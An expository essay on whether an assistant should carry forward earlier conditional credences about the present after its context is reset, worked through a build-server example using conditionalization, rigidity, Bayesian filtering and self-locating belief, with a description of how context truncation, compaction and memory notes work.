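# Should an assistant keep its earlier conditional credences about the present after its context is reset?

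## Credences, updating and what a context reset removes

A conditional credence is a degree of belief in one thing on the supposition of another, such as how confident someone is that a machine is broken, supposing that it fails a test. Philosophers who study rational belief disagree about whether an agent should keep its conditional credences over time. The disagreement now matters in practice because assistants built on language models routinely form opinions in one session and start the next with no memory of them.

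Suppose an assistant looks after a build server, the machine that assembles a team's software. On Monday it inspects the server and finds it almost certainly sound, so it concludes that a single failed test would probably be a false alarm. On Thursday, in a new session, the assistant has no memory of Monday, and a routine test fails. If Monday's opinion turns up in a saved file or a colleague's message, should the assistant use it to interpret the failure?

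### The server in numbers

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The philosopher Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, represents an agent's confidence by a function that assigns such numbers to propositions, with 1 for certainty that a proposition is true and 0 for certainty that it is false. The standard Bayesian account requires these numbers to behave as probabilities. None may be negative, a logical truth gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. After Monday's inspection the assistant's credence that the server is broken is 0.02, so its credence that the server is sound must be 0.98. (Whether a language model has beliefs in any full sense can stay open here. It is enough that some number fits its forecasts and choices.)

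A likelihood is the probability of a piece of evidence given a hypothesis. The test fails with probability 0.9 if the server is broken and with probability 0.1 if it is sound, and these two likelihoods describe the test, whatever anyone thinks about the server's present state. They are easy to confuse with a conditional credence, which runs in the opposite direction, from the evidence to the hypothesis. The usual definition is a ratio:

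cr(H given E) = cr(H and E) / cr(E), provided that cr(E) is not zero.

Let H be "the server is broken" and E "the test fails", both on Monday just after the inspection. The credence that the server is broken and the test fails is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The credence that the server is sound and the test still fails is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. The total credence in a failure is therefore 0.116, and cr(H given E) is 0.018 / 0.116, or about 0.155. In a thousand Mondays like this one, a test run straight after the inspection would fail about 116 times, and the server would be broken in about 18 of those cases. This conditional credence is the one at issue, and it is reasonable on Monday even though a broken server fails the test nine times in ten.

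Conditionalization is the rule for updating with a conditional credence. When an agent learns exactly E, its new credence in H should equal its old cr(H given E). If the test had failed on Monday, the assistant should have raised its credence that the server was faulty from 0.02 to about 0.155, and still thought the server was probably sound. The word "exactly" matters because an agent that learns E and something else has to conditionalize on both.

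Meacham distinguishes two readings of what counts as "old", and the difference matters more than usual for an assistant that works in sessions. Under the interval reading, the rule links an agent's credences at any earlier time with its credences at any later time, given all the evidence that came in between, so Monday's credences bear directly on Thursday's. Under the sequential reading, the rule links only the credences held just before and just after a new piece of evidence. Monday's credences then bear on Thursday's only through a chain of intermediate states, which an assistant whose session ended on Monday doesn't have. Meacham uses the interval reading unless he says otherwise, and it is the natural one for asking how Monday's opinion bears on Thursday's.

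Assume that each day a sound server breaks with probability 0.1, and somebody repairs a broken one with probability 0.1. These probabilities form a transition model, which gives the probability of one state of the world turning into another over a given time. Assume also that these probabilities do not depend on the server's earlier history, that a test's result depends only on the server's state at the time, and that the assistant hears nothing about the server between Monday and Thursday. The inspection and the failed test are three daily steps apart.

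### "Now" and "on Thursday"

The claim "the server is broken now" is an indexical proposition, which philosophers also call centred or self-locating. Its truth depends on when someone considers it, so someone can be right to reject it on Monday and right to accept it on Thursday. "The server is broken on Thursday" is a dated proposition. Its truth-value never changes because it names its time, although people may change their minds about it.

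On Monday, an assistant that knows the date can treat "the server is broken now" and "the server is broken on Monday" as interchangeable, with a credence of 0.02 in each. Its credence in "the server is broken on Thursday" is different, because the server has three more days in which to break. Conditional credences are also about particular days. The 0.155 is a credence that the server is broken on Monday, given that the test fails on Monday. The assistant could also express this credence using "now", but that causes a problem later, because on Thursday the sentence "if the test fails now, the server is probably still sound" refers to a different day.

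Ordinary speech often leaves the time implicit. "The server is sound" contains no word for the time, but its present tense means "now", so the claim is indexical. If someone copies that sentence into a file on Monday, a reader on Thursday who does not know the date of writing cannot tell which dated claim it was meant to express.

### What an assistant has in memory

A language model produces text using its weights and its context. The weights are numerical parameters set during training, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the knowledge they hold "parametric memory". The context is the text that the model can read while it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. The context has a maximum size, which on several recent Claude models is a million tokens, the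 word fragments in which models process text.

Even within one conversation, an assistant keeps track of what happened by rereading the earlier messages. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless", so the developer's program or OpenAI's servers supply the earlier messages again with every new one. On Monday afternoon, the Monday assistant "remembers" its inspection only because a record of it is still in the input. When the session ends, the assistant forgets the inspection because that record is no longer supplied, not through a separate act of forgetting.

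It can stop arriving in four ways, and they leave the Thursday assistant in rather different positions.

**Truncation** drops old text from a full context. OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* describe a simple version for a voice model with a small window of 32,768 tokens. A response may take up to 4,096 of these, which leaves 28,672 for input. When the conversation reaches that limit, the service drops the oldest messages without summarizing them. Developers can have it drop a fifth of the window at once instead of a little at every turn, which saves money on repeated processing. They can also switch truncation off, in which case an over-long input produces an error.

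Truncation keeps the recent part of the conversation word for word. If the inspection came early and a remark such as "as the server is fine, let us look at the code" came late, the remark may remain after the inspection is gone, leaving the assistant with a conclusion and no grounds for it. Developers can also cause a similar split deliberately. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a way to clear old tool results, the outputs that come back when a model runs a command or reads a file, while leaving the rest of the conversation in place. An inspection log could be cleared this way. With older Claude models, Anthropic also removes the step-by-step reasoning from earlier turns, so the model later sees its answers without the reasoning that led to them.

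**Compaction** replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and developers can choose to keep the last few turns verbatim. Anthropic advises developers to write their own summarizing instructions "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs", which implies that it sometimes does. A long conversation may be compacted repeatedly, so that a later summary is partly based on an earlier one.

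What survives depends on what the summary's writer thought was important. Monday's estimate of 0.02, for example, might be summarized as "server checked, no problems", without the number, the date or the remark about false alarms. A user could not always find out whether this had happened. In OpenAI's version, the compacted item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in encrypted form, and OpenAI does not intend people to read it.

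According to Anthropic, its programming assistant Claude Code responds to a compaction by reopening up to five of the files it had read or edited during the session, starting with the most recently modified. A file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a reference to its location. When a file comes back in full, the assistant sees its current contents, which may have changed since it last looked, whereas a summary contains only information from before the compaction.

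**Erasure** removes the whole of the earlier context. This is the default for the agents that Anthropic runs on its own servers: every session begins afresh, and when one ends, "any state the agent built up is gone", as Anthropic's *Using agent memory* puts it. A reset, in the sense that matters here, is the start of a session with the earlier context gone and the model's weights unchanged. (A company may of course replace the model between Monday and Thursday, but that is a different change, and the example assumes that it has not happened.)

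Erasure removes the inspection, the 0.02 and the 0.155 from the assistant's context. It doesn't change the weights, so the assistant still has general knowledge about servers, tests and false alarms, but it won't have this particular test's failure rates unless somebody supplies them again. The server and its logs also remain, and the assistant can inspect the server again. The record of Monday's session may still exist too, because Anthropic keeps the transcripts of these sessions until the customer deletes them. A session counts as erased if the assistant cannot read it in the new session, even if the full transcript is still stored.

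**Erasure with notes** is the same event, except that some saved text enters the new context. A note here is any text from an earlier session that can be read in a later one. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files and automatically adds an instruction to consult it before doing anything else, with the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment". For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log and a checklist of features, which Claude reads at the start of each session and updates before the end. Notes can also accompany compaction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* explains that Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models, by default warns a model with a memory tool to save what it needs before the summary replaces the conversation.

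Assistants are selective about what they write in their notes. Anthropic reports that when Claude writes Claude Code's automatic notes, it records things like a user's preferences, corrections and project decisions, and skips what it could work out from the code, including fixes found while debugging. A passing judgement about a server's health might or might not be recorded. Claude Code automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever comes first, and the assistant has to open the more detailed files when it thinks it needs them.

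For this problem, the most useful thing a note can include is its date. When Claude writes a note with the usual header, Claude Code stamps it with the time of writing, which Anthropic says is there to show how current the fact is. The stamp in effect turns "the server is sound" into "the server was sound on Monday", so the reader knows which day the claim was about, though not what has happened since. Without the stamp, a stale note, one that was correct when written but no longer describes the present, looks exactly like a fresh one.

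### Where the disagreement lies

"Should the assistant keep Monday's opinion?" runs together three questions, and people who seem to disagree about the server may be answering different ones.

1. Was the old conditional credence about the right time? The 0.155 concerned a test on Monday. An assistant with a perfect memory would face this question on Thursday as well, so it has nothing to do with resets. It would lose its importance if servers never broke and nobody ever repaired one.

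2. Do past opinions bind the present self at all? Suppose that Monday's assistant had also formed a credence about precisely the right thing, the server's state on Thursday given a failed test on Thursday. Conditionalization requires the later self to adopt it. Conditionalization is a diachronic norm, a rule about how an agent's attitudes at different times should fit together. Some philosophers accept only synchronic norms, which concern one time, and for them the fact that one used to think something has no special authority.

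3. What should an agent do when it cannot recall its past opinions? A norm might be correct for agents who remember and have nothing usable to offer those who do not. If the assistant has neither a memory nor a note of the 0.155, it cannot follow a rule by consulting that number, even if there is some sense in which it ought to end up where the rule would have taken it.

On what Meacham calls the narrow-scope reading of conditionalization, an agent that had certain credences and then got certain evidence must now adopt the result of updating those credences on that evidence. On the wide-scope reading, which he mostly uses, the rule forbids only the combination of having had those credences, getting that evidence and adopting something else. An agent whose Monday credences were badly mistaken violates the wide-scope rule if it corrects them on Thursday and complies if it carries the mistake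 forward, but the rule does not imply that it ought to carry the mistake forward. Meacham lists evidence loss and self-locating belief among the difficulties for conditionalization, and some philosophers have responded by starting from an ur-prior, a fixed initial credence function applied to whatever evidence the agent has at present.

Answering one of the three questions leaves the other two open. Someone who gives past credences full authority may still refuse to use the 0.155 on Thursday, because it was never a credence about Thursday. A person can also give past credences no authority but find Monday's note informative, as they would a report from a colleague who had inspected the server three days earlier.

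## Which conditional credences survive a change in the world

Monday's conditional credence of 0.155 is the wrong one for interpreting Thursday's failed test, because the server may have broken in the three days between. Conditionalization is a good rule only if the agent's conditional credences still hold when the evidence arrives.

### Rigidity

Rigidity is the condition that learning E leaves cr(H given E) unchanged. The philosopher Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, shows exactly how conditionalization depends on it. Suppose that an agent's credences change, and that its credence in E is above zero both before and after. The new credence in every H then equals the old cr(H given E) if and only if two things are true:

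1. The agent is now certain of E.
2. For every H, the new cr(H given E) is the same as the old one.

Only half of the proof Jeffrey describes matters here. If the agent is certain of E, its credence in "H and E" equals its credence in H, so by the ratio definition its new cr(H given E) equals its new credence in H. If rigidity holds, its new cr(H given E) also equals its old cr(H given E). Its new credence in H therefore equals its old cr(H given E), as conditionalization requires. Only the rigidity step uses the agent's earlier credences. Without rigidity, an agent that has become certain of E could have almost any credence in H and still obey the laws of probability.

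The same condition applies when evidence is uncertain. Jeffrey imagines someone who is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and knows that the reader is either Olivier or Gielgud. The voice makes the listener about 0.9 confident that it is Gielgud, though the listener couldn't say which features of the sound were responsible. The listener's other opinions about the reader should change only through that shift, and the opinions conditional on each name should stay the same. Now suppose that on Monday the log is partly garbled and the assistant becomes 0.7 confident that the test failed. Its credence that the server is broken given a pass is about 0.002, so its new credence that the server is broken should be 0.7 × 0.155 + 0.3 × 0.002, or about 0.109.

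Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, traces the usual argument for keeping conditional credences fixed to an idea of minimal change. An agent that has only become more or less confident of E has learned nothing about how to divide its confidence among the possibilities within E, so it has no reason to divide it differently. The argument assumes that all of the agent's changes of credence come from its new credence in E, a causal assumption that Rescorla says writers often leave implicit.

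In Rescorla's main example, a patient named John has a credence of 0.025 that he has a rare disease. The test gives a positive result for 95% of people who have the disease and 5% of those who don't. John reads his report as positive and raises his credence to 19/58, about 0.33. Then he rereads the report, sees that it was negative all along, and lowers his credence to 1/742. Ordinary conditionalization cannot undo a certainty, so Rescorla uses a more general version. John can correct himself because his conditional credences stayed the same while he was wrong about the report. They could stay the same because both readings bear on the same fact: whether he had the disease when he took the test.

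If John found the report two years later and wondered whether he had the disease now, he could no longer use 1/742 as the answer, and the assistant is in the same position on Thursday.

### Two ways to keep a credence

"Keep your conditional credence about the present" has two readings. On Monday, the assistant gave 0.155 to "the server is broken now, given that the test fails now." On the indexical reading, it gives 0.155 to the same words on Thursday, though "now" then refers to Thursday. On the dated reading, it still gives 0.155 on Thursday to the server's having been broken on Monday, given that the test failed on Monday. It also keeps whatever credence it had on Monday that the server would be broken on Thursday, given a test failure on Thursday.

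The indexical reading makes the assistant's credences inconsistent even before the test runs. On Monday the assistant has a credence of 0.02 in "the server is broken now" and a higher credence, 0.254 on the calculation below, in "the server is broken on Thursday". If it keeps the same credence in each sentence, then on Thursday morning it has different credences in two claims that it knows are either both true or both false. It should give up the 0.02, because the 0.254 was about Thursday from the start.

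Schwarz's *When centering matters* makes the same point with an example about rain. Dark clouds are gathering, and Schwarz does not yet believe that it is raining, but he will when it starts. Conditionalization cannot explain that change in general, because his present credence in "it is raining" might be zero, and ordinary conditionalization cannot raise a credence of zero. It may well explain his later credence that it rains at some time or other. Schwarz calls a proposition "stable" if its truth-value is guaranteed not to change in the near future, as with a theory in biology. He suspects that philosophers overlook the problem because their favourite examples are stable.

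It would be a mistake to conclude that an agent can simply delete the word "now" from its evidence. In another of Schwarz's examples, one theory predicts rain on Sunday and a dry Monday, and a second predicts the reverse. Someone who believes it is Sunday opens the blinds and sees rain, which supports the first theory. The stable part of the evidence, that it rains at some point around then, supports neither. An assistant has to turn "the test fails now" into "the test fails on Thursday", not into "the test failed at some point this week", and for that it needs to know the date. (An agent that is unsure of the date needs a further rule for shifting its beliefs forward, which the next section covers.)

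### From Monday to Thursday

The server is broken on a given day if it was broken the day before and nobody repaired it, or if it was sound the day before and then broke. If p is the chance that it is broken on one day, the chance for the next day is

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p.

Starting from Monday's 0.02, this gives 0.116 for Tuesday, 0.193 for Wednesday and 0.254 for Thursday. (Tuesday's figure matches Monday's credence in a failed test only because the example uses 0.9 and 0.1 for both the test and the daily changes.) The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth every day, so there is also a formula for any number of days n after the inspection:

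chance of being broken after n days = 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.8^n.

A failed test was probably a false alarm on Monday, but on Thursday it probably means the server is broken. The calculation has the same form as Monday's. The credence that the server is broken and the test fails is 0.254 × 0.9, or about 0.229. The credence that the server is sound and the test fails is 0.746 × 0.1, or about 0.075. These total about 0.303, so the credence that the server is broken given a failed test is 0.229 / 0.303, or about 0.754. In a thousand weeks that began like this one, the test would fail on about 303 Thursdays, and the server would be broken on about 229 of them.

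This calculation uses the inspection, the transition model and the test's error rates, all of which the assistant had on Monday. On Monday, it could therefore have calculated a credence of 0.754 that the server is broken on Thursday given a failed test that day. If it remembers everything and learns only that the test has failed on Thursday, conditionalization requires it to adopt 0.754. The rule never requires it to apply 0.155 to Thursday.

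In dated terms, rigidity holds in this example. The relevant conditional credence is 0.754 on Monday, on Thursday morning and after the test. The assistant's conditional credence changes only in indexical terms, from 0.155 to 0.754, and it changes before the test has produced any result. A defender of keeping earlier credences can accept 0.754, so a case in which a server has had time to break is not a counterexample to that view.

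### What stays fixed about the test

The probability of a failed test is 0.9 if the server is broken and 0.1 if it is sound, on both days. The credence needed for diagnosis, that the server is broken given a failed test, also depends on the base rate, which is the probability that the server is broken before anyone sees the result. A failure is nine times as probable from a broken server as from a sound one, so it multiplies the odds that the server is broken by nine, whatever those odds were. On Monday the odds were 1 to 49, and a failure would have made them 9 to 49, a probability of 0.155. On Thursday they are about 0.34 to 1, and a failure makes them about 3.07 to 1, a probability of 0.754.

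A positive result on Rescorla's medical test multiplies the odds of disease by 19, whatever the odds were beforehand. John's odds start at 1 to 39, so a positive result raises them to 19 to 39, a credence of about 0.33. In a clinic where half the patients had the disease, the same result would raise a patient's odds to 19 to 1, a credence of 0.95.

Likelihoods usually stay accurate longer than diagnostic credences because they describe how the test responds to the server's state, and the server can break without changing that relationship. But likelihoods can change too. Suppose somebody rewrites the test on Wednesday, and the new version fails 30% of the time even when the server is sound. A failure on Thursday is then only three times as likely if the server is broken as if it is sound, and the right credence falls from 0.754 to about 0.506. An assistant that used the old error rates would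 be too confident, even if it had carefully allowed for the time that had passed.

A likelihood can also change without anybody touching the test, because "broken" may cover several faults. Suppose the test always fails when the disk is full and fails half the time when the network is misconfigured. The likelihood of 0.9 is correct if four in five faults are full disks. If the team installs a bigger disk and the two faults become equally common, it drops to 0.75. The example assumes that the mix of faults stays the same, which is reasonable for three days but would be rash for a year.

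If Monday's assistant had already considered how a rewritten test might behave, it can treat news of the rewrite as further evidence and conditionalize on it. But it may have had no opinions about a rewritten test. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that some changes in conditional belief are basic, meaning that they don't result from conditionalizing on any factual information. He also argues that rigidity can fail when a change in an agent's beliefs gives it reason to change its conditional beliefs. He concludes that conditioning methods are tools for judgment, not valid rules of inference. That conclusion is compatible with conditioning working on an ordinary Thursday, when the test is unchanged and there is no news.

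### How long the inspection stays useful

Compare an assistant that has lost the inspection altogether but still has the error rates and the transition model. Because breakages and repairs are equally probable, the server is broken half the time in the long run, so this assistant starts from 0.5. A failed test takes its odds from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, and it answers 0.9. (The answer equals the likelihood of 0.9 only because the assistant started from even odds and the test's two error rates are the same.)

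| Days since the inspection | Credence that the server is broken | The same, given a failed test that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.254 | 0.754 |
| 7 | 0.399 | 0.857 |
| 14 | 0.479 | 0.892 |
| No inspection on record | 0.500 | 0.900 |

On Thursday the forgetful assistant is off by about 0.15, while an assistant that repeated Monday's 0.155 would be off by about 0.6. The forgetful assistant is already slightly more accurate on Tuesday, but an hour after the inspection it would be far less accurate. The right answer then is still about 0.155, or about 0.18 if the server can break or be fixed at any hour of the day, so an assistant that said 0.9 would probably send an engineer to look at a working server.

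So old information can be better or worse than none. In this example, an assistant that remembers the inspection and allows for the elapsed time gets the right answer on every row of the table, whereas the other two are sometimes badly wrong. The error on Thursday comes from using the inspection's result as though it had just come in.

How much an old inspection should affect the credence depends on the elapsed time relative to the rate of change. Here the inspection's effect halves about every three days. If the daily chances of breakage and repair were each 0.001, the effect would take nearly a year to halve. The right credence given a failure on Thursday would then be about 0.174, so repeating 0.155 would be only slightly wrong. If both chances were 0.5, the inspection would have no effect on the credence by the next morning.

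*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a general version of this decay. A "survival function" gives the probability that a fact true at one time still holds after a given interval, and a classic choice falls exponentially as the interval grows. The calculation also includes the probability that the fact has become true in the meantime. For the server, a machine that was sound on Monday has a 0.756 probability of being sound on Thursday, and one that was broken on Monday has a 0.244 probability. Weighting these by Monday's probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 gives 0.746, the same figure as before.

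The survival function here levels off at 0.5 because of the repairs. If nobody repaired the server, the chance that it was sound would fall towards zero, and the long-run rate of breakage would be 1. An assistant that had lost the inspection result and started from that rate would call the server broken whatever the test showed. The long-run rate is a reasonable substitute for a lost inspection result only if the world settles into a balance and the assistant has no other evidence of how long the machine has been running.

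### Revising beliefs and updating them

Researchers on belief revision, who mostly study which statements an agent accepts rather than its numerical credences, address this problem with a well-known distinction between revision and update. Katsuno and Mendelzon set it out in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, a chapter in Gärdenfors's collection *Belief Revision* (1992). An agent revises its beliefs when it gets new information about a static world, and updates them when the world they describe has changed, as when a company raises an employee's salary by 5% and alters the database. This sense of "update" is narrower than the usual Bayesian one, which also covers conditionalization.

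Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate the difference with a basket that contains either an apple or a banana. Someone who learns that there was never a banana in it should conclude that it contains an apple. Someone who learns instead that somebody has removed the banana, if there was one, should conclude that the basket contains an apple or nothing. Both learn that the basket has no banana in it, but if they began with even credences, the first would become certain of the apple and the second would still give it a credence of 0.5.

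One of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update explains the different result. Under it, an agent whose beliefs leave several possibilities open should work out how each one would have changed and then collect the results. The apple possibility is unchanged, and the banana possibility becomes one in which the basket is empty. Revision instead discards the banana possibility. The server's daily step is an update in this sense because it works out separately where the "sound" and "broken" possibilities might lead.

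Another postulate, that updating on something an agent already believes changes nothing, fits the server badly. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues read this as a preference for inertia over spontaneous change, and they object that some states of the world don't last. A server that breaks unannounced also changes spontaneously. A purely logical system of this kind could go on accepting "the server is sound" for months because nothing had contradicted it, while a transition model lowers the credence a little every day.

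Conditionalization can still work in a changing world if propositions are dated. Friedman and Halpern explain in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that revision requires static propositions, and dated propositions are static even when the world changes. They add that Bayesian updating makes a similar assumption. They then show that if every proposition in a system that performs Katsuno and Mendelzon's update is rewritten with a time-stamp, the result comes very close to meeting the standard requirements for revision. The remaining gap is mainly a technical condition on how the agent ranks possibilities, which other versions of revision theory had already relaxed. Much of the apparent difference between revision and update came from how people had chosen to describe the same process.

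Friedman and Halpern also find a weakness in update that matters when a test fails. In one example, an agent believes that her car has stayed in the parking lot, then discovers that its tank is no longer full. She should consider that somebody may have borrowed the car. Katsuno and Mendelzon's method uses only her current beliefs and attributes surprises to recent changes. With this method, she may conclude that fuel leaked, and she cannot correct what she believed about the past.

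A failed test on Thursday raises the same issue, because the assistant doesn't know whether the server has broken since Monday or whether Monday's inspection missed a fault. With dated propositions it doesn't have to choose between updating and revising. After the failure, its credence divides as follows:

- 0.709 that the server was sound on Monday and is broken on Thursday
- 0.045 that the server was broken on both days
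- 0.246 that the server is sound on Thursday and the failure is a false alarm

The first two add up to the 0.754. The assistant has mostly concluded that the world changed and has become somewhat less sure of Monday's inspection.

### Predict, then correct

Engineers who track changing systems usually do the calculation one step at a time, with a procedure called Bayesian filtering. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the general formulas, which for a system that changes by itself come to two steps. First, predict. For each state the system might now be in, add up the ways it could have got there:

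predicted(new state) = sum over old states of cr(old state) × P(new state given old state).

Then correct the prediction with the observation:

cr(new state) = P(observation given new state) × predicted(new state) / total,

where the total is the sum of the numerator over all the possible new states. The first formula uses the transition model, and turns 0.02 into 0.254 after three rounds. The second uses the likelihoods, and turns 0.254 into 0.754. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking things like aircraft from noisy measurements, has the same two phases, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note that one can view belief update as its predictive phase. In *How to change one's mind*, Schwarz likewise separates learning something new about one's situation from adjusting to a change in it, and he remarks that in practice the two always come together.

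The cycle handles any number of observations. If the assistant had also seen the test pass on Tuesday, it would predict a credence of 0.116 that the server is broken that day and correct this to 0.014 after the pass. It would then predict 0.111 for Wednesday and 0.189 for Thursday, and correct the latter to 0.677 after Thursday's failure. The earlier answer of 0.754 was for an assistant that had seen no test results between Monday and Thursday. The new answer of 0.677 is the credence the assistant already had on Monday that the server would be broken on Thursday, given a pass on Tuesday and a failure on Thursday.

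In principle, the assistant could get every one of these numbers by assigning a credence on Monday to each complete history of the server and then conditionalizing. From Monday to Thursday there are sixteen such histories, and over a month there are more than a billion. Friedman and Halpern point out that the standard way round this is the Markov assumption, on which the chance of moving from one state to another doesn't depend on how the system reached the first. The example made this assumption from the beginning. It allows a filter to carry forward a single number, the current chance that the server is broken, and throw the history away without any loss of accuracy about the present. (A filter that keeps only this number can't later reassess Monday's inspection.)

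Friedman and Halpern prove a similar result for their own framework. If an agent forms its beliefs by conditioning a fixed starting assessment of the possible histories on what it observes, it can derive each new assessment from the previous one. It projects the previous assessment forward by one step and discards whatever the new observation rules out. The proof also assumes that the agent always knows what time it is and never forgets what it has observed. An assistant that starts Thursday's session with an empty context has forgotten Monday's inspection, and unless somebody supplies the date, it doesn't know how many steps forward to project.

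## Carrying beliefs forward when the time itself is uncertain

In the cases so far, the assistant has always known what day it is, so it could turn "the test fails now" into "the test fails on Thursday" and conditionalize on the dated claim. An assistant that has lost track of the date can't do this. It needs credences in claims such as "today is Thursday", which conditionalization handles badly.

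### Why conditionalization fails for beliefs about the time

Suppose that on Monday the assistant sees the date and becomes certain that today is Monday. Its credence in "today is Monday" is then 1 given any evidence it considers possible, so conditionalization keeps it certain of this forever. An accurate clock showing Tuesday's date could correct the assistant, but on Monday the assistant had zero credence in seeing that date now. The conditional credence it needs is therefore undefined, and conditionalization gives no answer. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, makes the point with a person watching an accurate clock, who can reasonably go from being certain that it is one time to being certain that it is another.

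A little doubt on Monday wouldn't help. If the assistant had a credence of 0.99 that it was Monday and 0.01 that it was Tuesday, reading the clock the next day could raise its credence in Tuesday to 1. But the assistant would then adopt whatever it had believed on the supposition that it had misread the date on Monday. On that supposition, the inspection happened on Tuesday, so the assistant would conclude that it had just inspected the server.

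The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 that all beliefs are self-locating, and he expected this to change decision theory "very little". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* points out that adapting decision theory takes more work than he expected, which Lewis later acknowledged in a footnote.

### Moving each possibility forward

Meacham and Schwarz proposed much the same replacement. Both start by defining a possibility as a triple (w, i, t), where w is a complete history of the world, i is an individual in it and t is a time. Someone who is certain of one triple knows everything that ever happens, who they are and what time it is. An assistant that knows the whole history of the server but not today's date still considers several triples possible.

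Each triple has an epistemic successor, the next point in that individual's epistemic history. Schwarz (2012), in *Changing minds in a changing world*, takes this to be the next point where information arrives. Because w is a complete history, it already determines when that point comes. The new rule has two steps.

1. Shift. Move the credence in each possibility to its successor:

   shifted cr(w, i, t′) = cr(w, i, t), where t′ is the next time after t at which i receives information in w.

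2. Conditionalize the shifted credences on the new evidence E:

   new cr(A) = shifted cr(A and E) / shifted cr(E), provided that shifted cr(E) is not zero.

*Belief update across fission* (Schwarz 2015) gives an example in which an agent's credence is divided 5:4:1 between three possibilities. The shift leaves it divided 5:4:1 between their three successors. If the new evidence then rules out the last successor, the agent's credence is divided 5:4 between the other two.

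The rule also has a one-line version, which Schwarz, in *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, gives in a slightly different notation:

new cr(A) = cr(next A given next E).

Here "next A" means that A will be true when the agent next receives information. So the agent should still carry forward its conditional credence about what will be true next, but it need not carry forward its credence about what is true now, given evidence now.

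The server example can be limited to Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, the assistant knows that it will next receive information on Tuesday, when it will see the date and a test result. The server has four possible histories over the two days.

| Server's history | Credence before and after the shift | "Broken now" before the shift | "Broken now" after the shift | Credence after a failed test on Tuesday |
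|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, then sound | 0.882 | false | false | 0.457 |
| Sound, then broken | 0.098 | false | true | 0.457 |
| Broken, then broken | 0.018 | true | true | 0.084 |
| Broken, then sound | 0.002 | true | false | 0.001 |

The shift changes which day counts as "now" but leaves the credence in each history the same. The assistant's credence in "today is Monday" falls from 1 to 0, and its credence in "the server is broken now" rises from 0.02 to 0.116. The failed test then raises the second credence to 0.541, as the prediction-and-correction method did for Tuesday. Unlike that method, the shift needs no separate transition model, because the credences in the histories already include the chances of breakage and repair.

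In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz claims that his replacement rule has all the traditional virtues of conditionalization. Under the usual idealized conditions, following it uniquely maximizes expected accuracy, and only agents who follow it are safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

### Losing track of the day

The advantage over dated conditionalization appears when the assistant can't tell how long it will wait. Suppose it keeps its memory but has no clock. On Monday it considers its next information equally likely to arrive on Tuesday or Thursday, whatever happens to the server. That information will be an undated test result.

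After the shift, the assistant has a credence of 0.5 in each day. Its credence that today is Tuesday and the server is broken is 0.5 × 0.116, or 0.058. For Thursday the figure is 0.5 × 0.254, or 0.127. Now the test fails. Multiplying by the test's error rates gives four weights:

- Tuesday and broken: 0.052
- Tuesday and sound: 0.044
- Thursday and broken: 0.114
- Thursday and sound: 0.037

These add up to about 0.248, so the assistant's credence that the server is broken should be about 0.67. That lies between the correct credences if it knew the day, which are 0.541 for Tuesday and 0.754 for Thursday. Its credence that today is Thursday also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.61, because the server is more likely to have broken if more time has passed. If the assistant then sees Thursday's date, it can conditionalize on that too, which raises its credence that the server is broken to 0.754.

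The assistant was certain on Monday that it was Monday, and it is now uncertain what day it is, although it has made no mistake. Meacham gives a similar example in which someone glances at a clock, looks away and doesn't know how soon any further evidence will arrive. The shift doesn't depend on how much time actually passes. Even if the test result arrives on Thursday, an assistant that thought Tuesday and Thursday equally likely still has to start from 0.5.

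The rule is sequential in the sense explained earlier, because it applies only from one point to the next. If an engineer had written on Wednesday "I am working on the server now", the assistant would need to shift its beliefs to Wednesday, take in the message and then shift them to Thursday. It couldn't add the message to Thursday's evidence, because by Thursday the engineer might have gone home.

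Some possibilities have no successor. Meacham describes a person who will die if a fair coin lands tails. The tails possibilities have no successor in which she is alive, so if she finds herself alive afterwards, she should become certain of heads. Likewise, if the assistant could start its next session only while the server was working, then receiving any information at all would show that the server was working at that moment.

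A harder problem arises if an agent might have two successors, as when somebody copies it. If both inherited the original's full credence, the total could exceed 1. Meacham rescales the credences within each world, whereas Schwarz divides the original's credence between the copies. Schwarz objects to rescaling with a case in which an agent has a credence of 1/3 in being each of three people in the same world. One of them, X, will split into two people, one of whom will find that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. The other two won't split, and likewise one will find that it is Monday and the other that it is Tuesday. Rescaling gives each of the four successors 1/4, so the agent's credence that it descends from X rises to 1/2 and stays there whichever day it discovers. Under Schwarz's version with an even split, that credence stays at 1/3, which seems right, since the agent knew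 beforehand that it would learn one or the other.

### Pushing and pulling

In the calculations above, the opinions held on Monday about when information would next arrive determined how far each credence moved. Schwarz calls these "pushing" accounts, because the earlier state fixes the shift. On a "pulling" account, the later self first estimates how much time has passed, perhaps using an inner sense of time. It then shifts its earlier credences by that amount and conditionalizes on the rest of its evidence.

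If the later self is unsure how much time has passed, it can spread its estimate over several gaps. Let P(g) be the probability it gives to a gap of length g. Then

shifted cr(w, i, t) = sum over gaps g of P(g) × cr(w, i, t − g).

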